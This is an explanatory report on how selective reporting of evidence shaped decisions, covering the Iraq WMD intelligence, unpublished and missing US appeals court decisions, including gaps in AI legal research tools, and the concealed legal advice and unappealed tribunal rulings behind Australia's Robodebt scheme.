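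One witness brings the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Four independent witnesses bring them to 81 to 4, or 95%. But if one man gives four reports, the probability stays near 43%, because a man who has invented a laboratory will describe it again. His later reports can test little more than whether his story is consistent. The k in the formula is the number of sources. An analyst, or a minister reading a summary, who uses the number of reports instead will be almost certain after a few of them.

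The error also distorts the count in the formula from the previous section. Even if the reader sees every record on both sides, one informant who talks a lot can generate a huge number of supporting records.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations that three other sources corroborated Curveball's account. One of them was a defector and former Iraqi major whom the DIA had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The DIA had issued a notice saying so but never withdrew his report, which went into the October 2002 estimate and then Powell's speech without the notice.

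### The president's daily paper

The most powerful officials received the shortest documents. The WMD Commission told Bush that his daily briefings on Iraq had overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data". The commissioners thought these briefings were more alarmist than the estimate and left less room for doubt. The repetition gave the impression that many sources agreed when there were few. In some cases the agencies sent senior officials a report suggesting that a weapons programme existed but not the later information that cast doubt on it.

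That last practice is selection by content, without any intention to mislead. An editor with one page to fill will tend to choose a new report of a weapon over a note that last month's source may be unreliable, because the note contains nothing for a headline.

When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated, the White House refused its request for the daily briefs on Iraq's weapons and terrorist links. The senators wrote that without the briefs, they could not fully determine whether the agencies had passed on their judgments properly. The commission did see the briefs' articles on weapons.

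The agencies had also first given the committee nineteen volumes of material underlying their assessments. In October 2003 the committee's staff had to ask separately for any intelligence that contradicted those assessments. While looking for it, the agencies reported finding six more volumes that supported the assessments. The contradicting material arrived in late November, nearly six months after the first delivery.

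### Whether the selection changed the decision

The Senate committee in 2004 and the commission in 2005 found no evidence that anyone forced analysts to change their conclusions. But the CIA's ombudsman for such complaints told the committee that in 32 years he had not seen analysts take such a hammering from an administration, and the commissioners conceded that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". The commissioners also had no authority to examine how political leaders used the intelligence they received. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this left open the main question of whether the White House had already pushed the agencies too hard, even though the commission wanted officials to push them harder.

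Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had earlier studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, thought the inquiries expected too much of good procedure. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) he agreed that the analysis was bad. Analysts read each ambiguous report in the light of a general belief about Saddam, and did not notice how far their conclusions depended on it. But Jervis considered the belief reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and put up with years of sanctions that full cooperation might have ended, so the obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysts would have admitted how thin the direct evidence was and been less confident, but would have reached the same conclusion. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar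 views, which also counts against political pressure as the main explanation.

Jervis's argument depends on how good the evidence for the alternative was. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors kept that interview secret until the press obtained it early in 2003. In a speech in August 2002, while the interview was still secret, Cheney cited Kamel as a source for the claim that Saddam was again pursuing nuclear weapons. Kamel was a self-serving witness and analysts had reason to be cautious, so Jervis may still be right. But readers who had only the alarming part of Kamel's testimony could not weigh it properly.

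Suppose Jervis is right, and an honest estimate would have lowered the probability that Iraq had such weapons from, say, 95% to 70%. Whether this would have changed a decision depends on the decision-maker's threshold for war. Someone who compares the cost of war, C, with the harm of leaving the weapons alone, H, will favour war when the probability is above C/H. According to the 9/11 Commission, Wolfowitz wrote to Rumsfeld on 17 September 2001 that "even a 10 percent chance" of Saddam's involvement in the attacks would justify giving priority to removing the threat. He was writing about the attacks, not weapons, but someone with a threshold that low for weapons would favour war at either 70% or 95%.

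Levin argued that Bush's advisers shaped the intelligence to suit the policy, and he collected evidence that they wanted to remove Saddam well before the briefings of 2002. The same evidence suggests that the briefings did not cause the policy, which is a difficulty for his account. Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the region at the time, argued in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's *Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) published a note from Tony Blair to Bush that began "I will be with you, whatever". Blair sent it in July 2002, two months before the dossier.

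Events just before the war are also evidence against selection as the cause. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The missing doubt was now public, and the invasion still went ahead less than two weeks later. By then, however, the troops were in the Gulf, and calling them back would have been much harder than holding off in October 2002.

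Selection was more likely to have affected the vote in Congress, on 10 and 11 October 2002. Members had the classified estimate for about ten days before the vote and the public paper for a week. In 2004 Dana Priest reported in the Washington Post that no more than six senators had read the classified text beyond its five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, knew the classified version and voted no, partly because he thought a war would distract from al-Qaeda.

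The Senate approved the war by 77 votes to 23, so 28 senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. When the intelligence committee published its findings in 2004, its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, said that Congress would not have authorised the war if it had known what it knew by then. But by then Congress knew that Iraq had no weapons. Senators reading an estimate with every caveat restored would have learned only that Iraq probably had them, that the evidence was weak, and that the government's own centrifuge experts did not believe the claim about the tubes.

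## Unpublished court opinions in the United States

Before the Iraq war, officials and analysts chose which doubts to pass on. Judges on the United States courts of appeals similarly choose which of their rulings to publish, though they do so openly and under rules they mostly wrote themselves. In the year to 30 September 2025, they left 85.9% of their decisions unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*.

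An unpublished opinion is a decision that the court marks as not binding on later cases. Despite the name, many of these decisions are easy to read online, but others are missing even from the databases that lawyers pay to search.

### How a ruling comes to bind later judges

A precedent is an earlier ruling that judges follow when the same legal question comes up again, so that people with the same problem can expect the same answer. The federal courts of appeals, or circuits, hear appeals from trial courts, usually in panels of three judges. Twelve of the thirteen circuits each cover a region. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that a circuit's first published decision on a question binds every federal trial court in its region and all later panels of the same circuit. It binds them until the Supreme Court, Congress or, usually, a larger bench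 of the circuit's judges changes the rule. The Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, so a circuit's decision is often final.

Before the Second World War, the federal appeals courts published almost all their decisions in West's *Federal Reporter* law books. The number of appeals then rose steeply, partly because Congress had expanded civil rights and criminal law. According to Merritt McAlister's *Missing Decisions* (2021), judges responded in the 1970s and 1980s by deciding in advance that some rulings would make no law, so they could explain those rulings briefly. By 1985 the courts were publishing only 40.6% of their decisions on the substance of appeals.

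The unpublished share of federal appeals court opinions rose from 68.4% in 1990 to 87.0% in 2015, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 2.5*. It now ranges from 61.9% in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which covers the western states.

Growth in appeals explains only part of the change. The circuits issued 21,006 decisions on the merits in the year to June 1990 and 24,318 in the year to September 2025, a rise of 16%. Published decisions fell by almost half over the same period, from 6,635 to 3,432. Some of that fall may be because published opinions became longer and more careful, which the tables do not measure.

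Many unpublished decisions also come from a different process, in which staff lawyers draft them in cases without oral argument and judges then sign off. In 2025, 14,903 of the unpublished decisions gave reasons but carried no judge's name, so readers could not tell who wrote them. Another 1,157 gave no reasons, and 995 of those came from the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest.

### Not binding, not citable, not findable

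"Unpublished" can mean three separate restrictions on a ruling. The ruling may not be binding, so a later panel can disagree with it and decide the other way. It may not be citable, so a lawyer who has a copy still can't mention it to the court. Or it may not be findable, so the lawyer never learns that it exists.

Unpublished decisions are still not binding in any circuit. Ten of the thirteen circuits used to forbid or discourage lawyers from citing them, but a national rule ended those restrictions for decisions issued from 2007 onwards. Whether a lawyer can find a decision depends mostly on how the court files it.

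The restrictions affect judges in different ways. A judge who can read a non-binding ruling still has the full record and can choose to follow the ruling. If citing a ruling is banned, a judge learns of it only by coming across it independently. A ruling that nobody can find has a pass rate of zero, as defined earlier, whatever weight the judge would have given it.

### Whether a court may choose its own precedents

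In a 2000 tax refund case, the Eighth Circuit held that the Constitution forbade non-binding decisions. Faye Anastasoff had mailed her claim within the three-year limit, but it arrived a day late. She argued that the mailing date should count. The court had rejected the same argument in an unpublished 1992 decision, but she replied that its rules left it free to ignore that decision.

Judge Richard Arnold's opinion in the Eighth Circuit's *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000) ruled against her in these steps:

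1. The Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial power" and nothing more.
2. To decide a case, judges must state a rule of law and apply it to the parties.
3. Lawyers of the founding generation believed that a rule stated in this way bound the court in later cases, and that this stopped judges from deciding as they pleased.
4. The duty to follow a ruling did not depend on printing. Few American decisions appeared in print at the time, and judges also respected rulings they knew from memory or from a lawyer's notes.
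5. A court that frees itself from a ruling by not publishing it is therefore using a power the Constitution never gave it.

Arnold did not argue that courts had to print every opinion, and he accepted that they could overrule themselves if they gave reasons. He also considered the objection that judges had too many cases, and wrote that the answer was more judges or more time for each case, not "an underground body of law good for one place and time only".

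The full Eighth Circuit set the ruling aside four months later, because the government had paid Anastasoff her refund and there was nothing left to dispute.

A year later, a lawyer in a Social Security appeal cited an unpublished decision in his opening brief, which the Ninth Circuit's rules forbade. When the court asked why it should not discipline him, he pointed to *Anastasoff*. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), its decision in the case, Judge Alex Kozinski answered Arnold's argument.

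Kozinski doubted the first step, because he did not think the words "the judicial power" had ever been meant to determine how courts treat their earlier rulings. He mainly attacked the history in the third step. Binding precedent in the modern sense, he wrote, "came about only gradually over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries". Before that, lawyers and judges had relied heavily on treatises and had treated earlier rulings as evidence of the law, and a judge could reject a ruling as mistaken.

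He also pointed out that a trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges, that one circuit's rulings do not bind another, and that nobody thinks these limits unconstitutional. He reasoned that if the Constitution allows them, courts must have some freedom to decide which rulings bind whom, and may use it to make routine decisions nonbinding. The court upheld its rule but did not punish the lawyer.

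Kozinski's constitutional argument is stronger. Arnold's depends on the founders having believed in a strict duty to follow earlier rulings, and the evidence that they did is mixed. But Arnold's complaint about fairness does not depend on what the founders believed. A court that does not have to follow its ruling on one late refund claim can treat the next taxpayer differently without explaining why. The history in Hart does little to justify banning citation of unpublished opinions, since a judge can hear about an earlier ruling without having to follow it. Kozinski relied on the judges' workload to justify the ban.

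### The workload defence and Rule 32.1

Kozinski describes an unpublished decision as close to a letter to people who already know the facts. A binding opinion has to make sense to strangers, and judges must think about how each sentence could apply to cases they have not seen. They cannot write every decision that carefully.

Caseloads help explain why federal appeals courts leave many opinions unpublished. Congress has authorised 167 full-time judgeships for the twelve regional circuits. If those judges had written all 24,318 merits decisions of 2025, each would have written about 146, or nearly three a week, while also voting on about 290 cases assigned to colleagues. Semi-retired judges take some of the cases, but the workload would still be heavy. William Pryor, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, argued in a 2017 newspaper article that thousands of deportation and Social Security appeals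 depend on their particular facts, and that published opinions in most of them would only delay people who need a quick answer.

Making every decision binding could also hurt the people Arnold wanted to protect. In *Fairness and precedent*, a note on the Anastasoff case, Daniel B. Levin argued that a large increase in precedent would disadvantage the poorest litigants, because somebody has to pay for the extra research.

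These arguments are much stronger against making unpublished decisions binding than against letting lawyers cite them. The judges who wanted to keep the citation bans replied that if lawyers could cite unpublished decisions, judges would feel obliged to write them more carefully, and the time saved would disappear. In 2005 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, tested this by surveying circuit judges and a sample of lawyers. Judges in circuits with bans tended to expect more work if the bans ended, but in the two circuits that had recently relaxed their rules, most judges reported little change in their workload. The second group's answers are better evidence because those judges had experienced the change, though they were still judging their own workload from memory. The lawyers mostly favoured allowing citation.

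The other argument for the bans was that only some lawyers could get unpublished decisions, so allowing citation would have favoured large firms and government departments with files of their own. That argument looked out of date by 2001, when West had begun to print unpublished decisions in the Federal Appendix and commercial databases carried them too. The E-Government Act of 2002 then required every federal court to put its "written opinions" on a searchable website, whether or not it had marked them for publication. Even so, in the 2005 survey fourteen lawyers said unpublished opinions were often harder to get than published ones, while twelve remarked on how accessible they had become.

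Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1 followed in 2006, more than fifteen years after the courts' policy body began studying the question. It bars circuits from restricting the citation of unpublished federal decisions issued on or after 1 January 2007. Each circuit still decides how much weight these decisions carry, and all treat them as non-binding. Lawyers gained the right to cite thousands of decisions a year, but they can use it only for decisions they can find.

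### Decisions that the databases do not hold

McAlister tested that assumption by comparing the number of merits decisions the circuits reported each year with the number of entries in the main legal databases for the same dates.

| Year to 30 September | Decisions reported by the courts | Westlaw | Lexis | Bloomberg Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34,045 | 24,446 | 24,826 | 24,716 |
| 2018 | 31,408 | 24,425 | 33,528 | 32,820 |

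In 2017, more than a quarter of the decisions had no matching entry. At least 25% were missing in most circuits, and close to half in some. Yet a Westlaw representative had told McAlister that only about 300 such decisions were missing from 2006 onwards.

By 2018 Lexis and Bloomberg Law had more entries than there were decisions because they also held procedural orders and duplicates, but their coverage was still incomplete. Lexis had 11,546 entries for the Ninth Circuit against 7,386 merits decisions, and that surplus hid shortages in other circuits such as the First, where it had only 334 entries against 760 decisions. Surplus entries make coverage look better than it is under her method, so the true gaps are probably larger than her figures.

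Rantanen, who studies the court that hears patent appeals, pointed out in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals* (2022) that she had compared totals rather than individual cases. For the First Circuit, however, she did both. She and an assistant went through a year of its judgments and found 625 ordinary appeals decided on the merits, of which 253 (40%) were missing from all three databases.

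The cause was how the First Circuit labels its decisions. It calls some "opinions" and others "judgments", and posts only the opinions on its free website. The databases collect mainly from court websites. All three databases held the 361 merits decisions that had an opinion on the website, and only 45 others. The remaining judgments are available through PACER, the federal courts' online filing system, but it charges ten cents a page and has no full-text search, so a lawyer looking for rulings on pepper spray would already have to know the case's name or number.

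Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, won an appeal of that kind in March 2017. He said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in arm and leg restraints, shortly after knee surgery, and had told him to "die quick". The First Circuit relied on rulings from other circuits to decide that a jury could find the force malicious and that the officer was not yet entitled to immunity. Its decision was more than 1,000 words long and was in none of the databases.

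Most of the missing decisions were less interesting. Their median length was 140 words, and 51 of the 253 cited no case law. The court upheld the decision under appeal in 228 (90%). People without lawyers brought 49% of the missing appeals, compared with 32% of all the circuit's cases that year. Criminal appeals made up 67% of the missing decisions and 32% of all merits decisions, but the second figure also counts requests for permission to appeal and other applications that the sample leaves out, which exaggerates the gap.

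These missing decisions can mislead in opposite directions, depending on the question. A reader who uses a database to estimate how often appeals succeed will probably overestimate it, because so many of the missing appeals failed. But a prisoner looking for a favourable ruling on pepper spray may conclude that the First Circuit has none.

The pattern varies by court and type of case. Michael Kagan, Rebecca Gill and Fatma Marouf found in 2018 that many unpublished decisions in immigration appeals, and in some circuits most of them, were missing from Westlaw, and to a lesser extent from Lexis. Rantanen found a much better record at the patent court. Of the appeals filed there in 2015, 31% had no final document on the court's website, but most of those had ended because the person appealing gave up or failed to pursue the case, and only sixteen had been decided on the merits. However, rulings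 on whether the court could hear an appeal at all were almost entirely absent, so a lawyer would have trouble learning how the court treats late or misdirected appeals.

McAlister's *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023) later extended the work to all twelve regional circuits. Her team read and coded more than 11,000 merits decisions from the first half of 2017. The database they used lacked more than 5,000 other decisions that gave reasons, and 85% of those involved prisoners, criminal defendants or people without lawful or permanent immigration status.

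The federal government is a party to every federal criminal appeal and every immigration appeal, so its lawyers receive those rulings whether or not anyone else can find them. The person on the other side usually receives only the ruling in their own case. Australia's welfare department had the same advantage with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

### Bias in the published pool

Studying only published decisions can also give a skewed picture, even when unpublished ones are easy to find. In *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (2022), Brown, Ford and colleagues found that circuits publish decisions at significantly lower rates in appeals by prisoners and immigrants than in appeals generally, and at a higher rate when the United States brought the original case. Because only published decisions are binding precedent, prisoners' and immigrants' appeals contribute less than their share to the law that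 governs those groups.

Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020), in *The Problem of Data Bias*, used software to analyse the text of more than 150,000 published opinions from 1970 to 2010, looking for signs of selection. Circuits assign cases to panels largely at random, so Republican and Democratic appointees should receive much the same mix. If the published cases differ with the party of the judges, something after assignment probably caused the difference, most likely the choice of which opinions to publish. The researchers found strong evidence of such differences.

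That result mainly weakens research on judges. For decades scholars had compared published rulings to see whether judges appointed by different parties decide similar cases differently. If judges' politics also affect which cases get published, the published rulings of the two groups may cover different kinds of case, and comparing them may show a political influence that does not exist or hide one that does.

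In trial courts, selection can happen before there is any opinion to publish. Nancy Gertner, a former federal trial judge, described an imbalance she called "Losers' Rules". A judge who ends a lawsuit early has to explain why, but a judge who lets it continue can often do so in one line. Suppose a judge receives 100 requests from employers to throw out discrimination claims, grants 40 with written opinions and refuses 60 without. Anyone reading the opinions sees employers win every time, although they lost most of their requests. Later judges looking for guidance will find many explanations of why a claim was too weak and few of why one was strong enough.

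### Whether the selection changed rulings

The studies of missing decisions and of published ones show that lawyers, scholars and judges can have a distorted picture of what courts decide. They do not show that a judge decided a case wrongly because of that distortion. Showing that would require a later case that would have been decided differently had the judge seen a missing ruling.

Jones's case is the closest example. An official who violates someone's rights is usually immune from paying damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. Prisoners therefore need to be able to cite earlier wins. In 2019 the First Circuit rejected pepper-spray claims from two other prisoners, when neither side could easily have found the ruling for Jones. McAlister accepts that all three decisions may have been right, since the facts differed. The ruling for Jones would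 not have bound the later panels, but it might have changed how the two prisoners argued their cases.

A second missing ruling did become known, but its history suggests that this depended heavily on luck. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, revived the claim of a prisoner named Bey who said that officials had held him beyond his release date. The decision was not on Westlaw, but trial judges in southern Illinois knew about it and cited it at least seven times. Until Westlaw added it, lawyers elsewhere could learn of it only through those citations.

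McAlister's 2023 article has stronger evidence of unequal treatment, though not of wrong results. People without lawyers, who bring nearly half of all federal appeals, received decisions about half as long on average as people with lawyers. This held when she compared appeals that matched in outcome, publication status and whether they had oral argument. The word counts are reliable, since a second check of about 400 entries found few errors. But she could not control for the strength of each appeal, and a weak argument may need only a short answer. A short decision may therefore be correct, though it gives the loser and later readers less explanation.

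Bargaining over publication could also affect results. Ben Grunwald's *Strategic Publication* (2018) argues that when three judges disagree, they can agree to leave the decision unpublished instead of dissenting publicly or compromising on the law. The decision then sets no binding precedent and attracts little attention, so a judge might accept a result that he or she would have opposed in a published opinion. If this is common, publication changes who wins as well as what outsiders can see. But it is hard to prove because the bargaining would take place in private.

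### AI tools that search case law

Westlaw's AI research functions, which some federal judges use, cannot retrieve a decision that Westlaw lacks. In 2018 Westlaw had 388 entries for the First Circuit's 760 merits decisions, so an AI search of that year's rulings would have missed at least about half of them. Westlaw's coverage may have improved since then, as Lexis's did within a year.

Courts and researchers have paid more attention to AI tools that cite nonexistent cases than to tools that leave out real ones. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the researcher Damien Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases with reported improper use of AI in a court filing by June 2026. About 60% involved people without lawyers. Nobody keeps a comparable count of real rulings that AI tools leave out.

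The best-known test of commercial tools has the same limit. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI products from the owners of Westlaw and Lexis and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. They scored answers on whether they were correct and whether the cited source supported them, so a tool could do well on both even if its database lacked the one ruling that mattered. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study, first released in 2024, tested older versions of the products. The more recent *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tests surveys of state statutes, not of court decisions.

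Missing data can also limit a capable model. In a Princeton test, GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references in legal citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* attributes this to a lack of access rather than ability, because free legal databases often omit the official page numbers. It adds that many opinions are available only by subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, or "sometimes not even there".

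Some builders of legal search tools leave case law out on purpose. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers whose clients are too poor to hire one. Its designers decided against including all state and federal case law because they could not reliably tell which rulings a higher court had since overturned. About 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed, and a defender who relied on one could harm a client. The tool instead searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which carry alerts about overturned cases. This is a careful choice, but it means defenders will find a ruling mainly if a colleague has already used it or written about it, much as lawyers outside southern Illinois could find Bey's.

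None of these tests measured whether a tool tells its users that decisions are missing, or whether it marks the ones it cites as non-binding. Westlaw prints a notice at the top of an unpublished appeals decision saying that it was not selected for the Federal Reporter, but a tool that splits the decision into passages could retrieve one from the middle without the notice. Adding the missing decisions would make this problem worse. In 2025 the regional circuits issued 19,728 unpublished decisions with reasons and 3,420 published ones, so a complete database would contain far more non-binding rulings than binding ones. A retriever that ranked them only by similarity to the question could easily fill its limited results with non-binding rulings.

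## Rulings and legal advice that stayed inside the department in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Like the American government in immigration appeals, the Australian government received every tribunal ruling on the debts it claimed under Robodebt, while the people it billed usually saw only the rulings in their own cases.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, mostly under the name Centrelink, while a separate Department of Social Services handled the policy and the law. Both held adverse records, which are records that count against the position of the body holding them. That body can usually find them more easily than anyone else, but it has the least reason to share them. Here they included several hundred tribunal rulings against the debts and legal advice from 2014 that the plan conflicted with the law. Much of this became public only through the Royal Commission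 into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Human Services wanted to catch people who had under-reported their earnings. The tax office had figures from employers, but these gave only a total for the year and the start and end dates of the person's work.

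From July 2015 Human Services compared those totals with what people had declared and asked them to explain any difference. According to Royal Commission passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, if someone did not reply, or could not account for earnings from as much as five years earlier, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as income.

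Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the year, claims benefits for them, and declares everything correctly. If her employer reported that she worked the whole year, averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under invented rules that pay her $600 a fortnight and take away 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200, it is

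false debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200

The scheme would claim $5,200, two-thirds of the $7,800 she received, though she owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty of $520. The tax office's figure of $26,000 is correct, but the scheme gets the debt wrong by ignoring when she earned it.

Averaging works for people whose pay is steady. Before 2015 staff used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence, and the Royal Commission accepted that use as legitimate. Robodebt involved no artificial intelligence. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes it as little more than the full automation of an existing process. Terry Carney, a law professor, was one of the tribunal members who ruled against the debts, so he is both a witness and a critic of the scheme.

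Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but a method that almost never gives the right amount needs a justification other than accuracy.

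### The 2014 legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

The Human Services staff who designed the scheme thought that a section of the Social Security Act already allowed averaging, but the section allowed it only in specified circumstances. In October 2014 they discussed the plan with Social Services at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. Social Services' lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In November David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that his team would not support a method that "does not accord with legislation", as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts.

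Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the plan, passed them to two of his staff with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Three days after Social Services commented on a draft brief for the minister, it received a new version from which Withnell had removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" and any mention of new legislation. The final brief mentioned the need for legislation but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed it on 20 February.

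On 25 March the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. It did not mention averaging or the legal objection to it, and it promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it.

The American public paper on Iraq's aluminium tubes gave an accurate count of the experts' opinions but left out who held them. The Robodebt Cabinet proposal was more misleading, because its promise of "no change" was false. Ministers therefore lacked a record and had been specifically assured that they did not need one. The Royal Commission concluded that Marise Payne, then the human services minister, was entitled to rely on that assurance.

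The Royal Commission found that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell called this an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why Social Services had apparently dropped its objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that neither Campbell nor Morrison had engaged in corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether Cabinet was misled.

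Some of the people involved probably believed the plan was sound. The Royal Commission could not conclude that the two officials who helped remove averaging from the text meant to mislead anyone. InDaily's *Robodebt debacle a 'stuff-up', not conspiracy* (2022) reports that Finn Pratt, who headed Social Services at the time, argued that the affair was a mistake and not a conspiracy, but conceded that bureaucracies can be good at limiting the damage from adverse reports. When the Royal Commission showed him a January 2015 email in which one of his officials had strongly advised against the plan, he called it "excellent advice" but did not remember receiving it.

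Bad news repeatedly failed to reach the top of the department. In mid-2015 Human Services tried the scheme on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget process had assumed, so the department would have to average most people's income. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but a manager wrote in an email that November that it was not going to her. The Royal Commission thought that either she had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to deliver them.

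### The Ombudsman's investigation

By January 2017 newspapers were full of complaints about the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate federal departments, opened an inquiry.

Human Services still had no legal advice of its own on the scheme when its acting head asked for some on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she was concerned that the advice might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman. The advice, which would have been an adverse record, was never finished.

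Social Services had legal advice. On 16 January its officials, including the deputy secretary Serena Wilson, met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the advice, although all the officials knew about it. The department later handed it over together with new, more favourable advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure.

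According to Royal Commission findings reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Social Services gave the Ombudsman the two pieces of advice and said that the 2014 advice concerned a different plan, which Human Services had since adjusted to meet the objections. Human Services had made no such adjustment. Social Services withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which described the plan they were assessing and would have shown that it was the same one.

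A count of documents would have recorded the 2014 advice as delivered, even though the Ombudsman had been told that the advice no longer applied. An auditor who checks only whether a record has arrived can miss this, because the document that explains the record may be missing.

On 7 April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements. Human Services then used the report to defend it. In a press article preserved by News Sniffer, the department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, answered claims that the scheme was illegal by saying that an "independent review" had found that the system "meets all legislative requirements".

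The Ombudsman's findings depended heavily on what the two departments had chosen to tell the office, so they were less of a second opinion than a reader would naturally assume. The many reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories had depended on Curveball in much the same way. Concealment was not the only reason for the result. Carney notes that the Royal Commission also found a culture of "keeping in with government" at the Ombudsman's office, which had strong powers it did not use and left its own doubts about legality out of its reports.

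### Rulings that only an appeal could make public

A month before the Ombudsman reported, a tribunal had already ruled that the debts were unlawful.

People who disputed a debt had to ask the department to review it before they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with two tiers. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its rulings. When a senator asked why, a tribunal official replied that the private hearings were probably part of the reason (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, *Question No. BE17-097*, 2017). The privacy protected people whose cases involved their health, income or family. Either side could appeal to the second tier without permission, and cases there became public.

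A claimant who had won seldom had reason to appeal, so the department alone could decide whether a ruling against it became public. Suppose the first tier rejects 80 debts and accepts 20, a quarter of the losing claimants appeal, and the department never does. The public tier then receives five cases, all from the 20 that the department won, and the 80 rulings against the department never become public.

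On 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five rulings that averaged debts were unlawful. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that he found claimants did not have to produce old payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence". He told the Royal Commission that the department normally "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy. It did not appeal any of his. In September he learned that the government would not renew his position at the tribunal. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this decision was meant to prevent scrutiny.

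Hundreds of other rulings went the same way. According to the Canberra Times, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the department had used averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, gave the first figure as 424 in a speech to parliament on 9 August 2023 (*Transcript*, 2023). The Royal Commission had issued a corrected edition of its report on 11 July, four days after the first, so 424 may be the corrected number. On either count, the tribunal rejected averaging in about 79% of these cases. Carney counts about 210 rulings that called the scheme unlawful, which may be a subset of the rulings against averaging.

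The 114 rulings that accepted averaging gave the department less support than their number suggests because, according to the Royal Commission, they were made without considering the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. In early 2017 the tribunal asked the department for written argument on exactly why the debts were lawful, but the department provided none, according to Austaxpolicy, an Australian blog on tax and welfare policy. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records Shorten telling parliament that in more than 500 cases the government's lawyers never argued that any law allowed averaging.

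The department appealed none of the adverse rulings. Austaxpolicy found only one averaging case that had reached the second tier by the time it wrote, and the claimant had brought that appeal. He had already won on the need for actual fortnightly figures but still thought his debt was too high.

Human Services thought the tribunal was wrong hundreds of times but never asked the higher tier to correct it. The department may have had innocent reasons not to appeal. Many debts were small, and an appeal costs money and puts the claimant through a second hearing. A first-tier ruling also settled only the case in front of it. The Royal Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carry on averaging, somewhat as American judges may disregard an unpublished opinion. But these reasons would make sense if the department had accepted its defeats or thought them unimportant,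 and it instead believed the rulings were wrong.

In April 2018 Carney offered his own explanation in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality*. First-tier rulings were private, and he asked, "might it be that the emperor fears being seen in public?" The Royal Commission later wrote that not appealing had "shielded" Social Services from the publicity an appeal would have brought.

So the only official finding available to the public on whether the scheme was lawful was the Ombudsman's. The opposite finding was in hundreds of letters to individual claimants.

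### "It is not possible"

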